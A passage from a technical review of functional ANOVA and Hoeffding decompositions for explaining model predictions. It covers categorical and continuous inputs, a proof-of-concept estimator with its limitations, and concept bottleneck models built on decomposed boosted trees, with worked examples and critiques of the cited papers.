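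Many features have more than two categories. Analysts often replace such a feature with one yes-or-no column per category, but then f appears to have interactions between columns that encode a single feature. In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (ICML 2026) avoid this with building blocks that compare each category of a feature with the feature's last category. If every combination of categories is possible, the blocks give the unique decomposition exactly. Under independence, they give Hoeffding's decomposition.

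The number of unknowns equals the number of possible combinations of feature values, and Ferrere and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact solution at about 10,000. Thirteen binary features give 8,192 combinations, which is within the limit, but fourteen give 16,384. Real tables usually contain far fewer distinct rows than there are possible combinations. For a table with r distinct rows, r building blocks are enough, but different choices of blocks can give different terms. Ferrere and colleagues prefer the choice with the simplest terms.

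Impossible combinations also need more care than the paper suggests. The sea turtle cannot be both male and carrying eggs, so one of the four combinations never occurs. The block for the pair then no longer averages to zero, because its sum of +1s and −1s is missing a term. A decomposition that uses this block violates hierarchical orthogonality, although Ferrere and colleagues state that their terms satisfy it whichever combinations are possible. Leaving the block out solves the problem here, since a constant and two single-input terms can match any three outputs. The right choice is much less obvious with many features and many missing combinations. Ferrere and colleagues write in their 2025 paper on binary inputs that no single best decomposition is known for this setting.

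Dividing each term's value equally among its inputs also gives credits for single predictions. In the AND example, the row x1 = 1, x2 = 0 has an output 0.4 below the mean. The terms give x1 a credit of 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 and x2 a credit of −0.25 − 0.2 = −0.45. Shapley's rule gives 0.2 and −0.6 with the joint law. With the product law it gives the same credits as the terms, but only because the example is symmetric. For x1·x2 with normal inputs and a correlation of 0.5, the terms give credits of 0.55 and −1.05 at x1 = 2, x2 = 0, while Shapley's rule with the product law gives −0.25 to each input.

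Ferrere and colleagues used such credits to explain how a neural network tells handwritten digits apart. For a picture of an 8, they examined how each of the 784 black-or-white pixels affected the probability of a 3. Pixels on the right, where the two digits overlap, raised that probability, and pixels on the left that close the loops of the 8 lowered it. The example illustrates the method reasonably well but tests it only weakly, because a person would expect this result.

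### An explicit basis for continuous inputs

In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to continuous inputs between −1 and 1. Each building block for a group of inputs is a product of Legendre polynomials, one for each input, divided by the group's joint density. Every Legendre polynomial after the constant integrates to zero from −1 to 1, and the first two of these are x and (3x² − 1)/2. Averaging over the joint distribution cancels the density, as before, and leaves that zero integral.

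Continuous inputs need infinitely many building blocks, so the blocks must do more than satisfy the constraints. Ferrere and colleagues prove that the blocks form a Riesz basis, so every f with finite variance has exactly one expansion in them, and any change in f changes the multipliers by at most a fixed factor times the size of that change. The blocks for a group also span exactly the space that contains the group's term, a space that earlier theorems had defined only indirectly.

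The theorem assumes that the joint density stays between two positive constants everywhere in the box. This excludes inputs with impossible combinations and normal inputs, whose density falls towards zero in the tails. For two inputs, the theorem is therefore more restrictive than that of Il Idrissi and colleagues, which allows normal variables with any correlation short of ±1. The values of the constants also matter, because the blocks become very large where the density is low.

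To try out the basis, Ferrere and colleagues wrote a simple estimator that needs only a sample of inputs and the model's outputs. The analyst

1. squeezes every feature into the interval from −1 to 1;
2. estimates the density of each feature and each pair;
3. computes the building blocks up to a chosen polynomial degree and a chosen group size;
4. selects the useful blocks and finds their multipliers by least squares.

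The group size must stay small because the number of blocks grows combinatorially. The numbers below are for polynomials up to degree 5.

| Features | Single features only | With pairs | With triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 41 | 741 | 7,741 |
| 81 | 406 | 81,406 | 10,746,406 |

Ferrere and colleagues tested the estimator on six data sets, with up to four kinds of trained model for each. Using main effects and pairwise terms, or main effects alone, the estimator reproduced at least 85% of the variance of each model's output. For the superconductor data set, which has 81 features and 21,263 rows, they used only main effects, which reproduced between 86% and 89% of the variance.

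They conclude that terms of one or two inputs capture most of what these models do. The part these terms miss may come from estimation error rather than from interactions among three or more inputs. A neural additive model is a sum of one-feature functions, so its main effects should reproduce it. On the California housing data, the estimator explained only 94% of such a model's variance, and the missing 6% must be the estimator's own error. It also left 14% of the variance of an XGBoost model unexplained on these data, whereas TreeHFD left about 1% unexplained for a different XGBoost model.

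No one has proved that the estimator converges, or how fast. Ferrere and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work and present the estimator only as a proof of concept. The method divides by an estimated density, so errors are largest where data are few. The squeezing step can also break the assumption behind the basis, because applying tanh to a standardised normal feature gives it a density that falls to zero at both ends of the interval. The program raises any estimated density below about 0.01 to that value, which prevents numerical failures but changes the building blocks where the density is low.

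### Concept bottleneck models

The decomposition has also become part of a model's design. A concept bottleneck model first scores an image for concepts that people can name, such as "beak" or "legs", and then predicts the class from these scores alone. The prediction is usually based on a weighted sum of the scores, which is easy to interpret if it involves few concepts. But Bénard, Arfib and colleagues (2026), in *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images*, cite a well-known model that uses about 50 concepts for each of ten classes, ten times the recommended number.

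They argue that the weighted sum is partly to blame. Concept scores are correlated, and the true relation between scores and classes is often curved. A weighted sum can then improve its accuracy by adding irrelevant concepts whose errors compensate for one another. Bénard and colleagues replace the weighted sum with boosted trees and make these readable with TreeHFD. Their method

1. scores every image for every concept with a model trained on both pictures and text, and rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1;
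2. trains an XGBoost model for each class and decomposes it;
3. keeps only the terms whose variance exceeds a chosen fraction of the output's variance;
4. trains and decomposes the models again with the remaining concepts, requiring the output to rise or fall steadily with a concept's score where the first round showed such a trend.

Step 3 selects concepts by their structural contribution and ignores the correlative one. This is sensible because a negative covariance could otherwise hide a concept that the model depends on. This selection can also keep two nearly identical concepts with opposite effects, as in the earlier example of x1 − x2.

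To explain one prediction, Bénard and colleagues look for a prime implicant. This is a set of concepts whose scores guarantee the predicted class whatever the other scores are, and from which no concept can be dropped without losing that guarantee. Suppose the score for "bird" minus the score for "dog" starts at 0.2, and three concepts add to it.

| Concept | Contribution for this image | Lowest possible contribution |
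|---|---|---|
| Beak | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Wings | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| Tree branch | 0.1 | −0.2 |

With the beak at its actual value and the other two at their lowest, the difference is 0.2 + 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.0, so the beak alone guarantees "bird". The wings alone do not, because the difference could fall to 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.0 − 0.2 = −0.2.

Bénard and colleagues report that their models outperform sparse weighted sums in ordinary classification and in detecting objects in overhead images. However, the explanations rely again on an assumption that the decomposition was meant to avoid, because a prime implicant lets every other score take its worst value at the same time, even if no image has that combination. The guarantee is therefore stronger than a user needs for real images, and the list of concepts may be longer than necessary.
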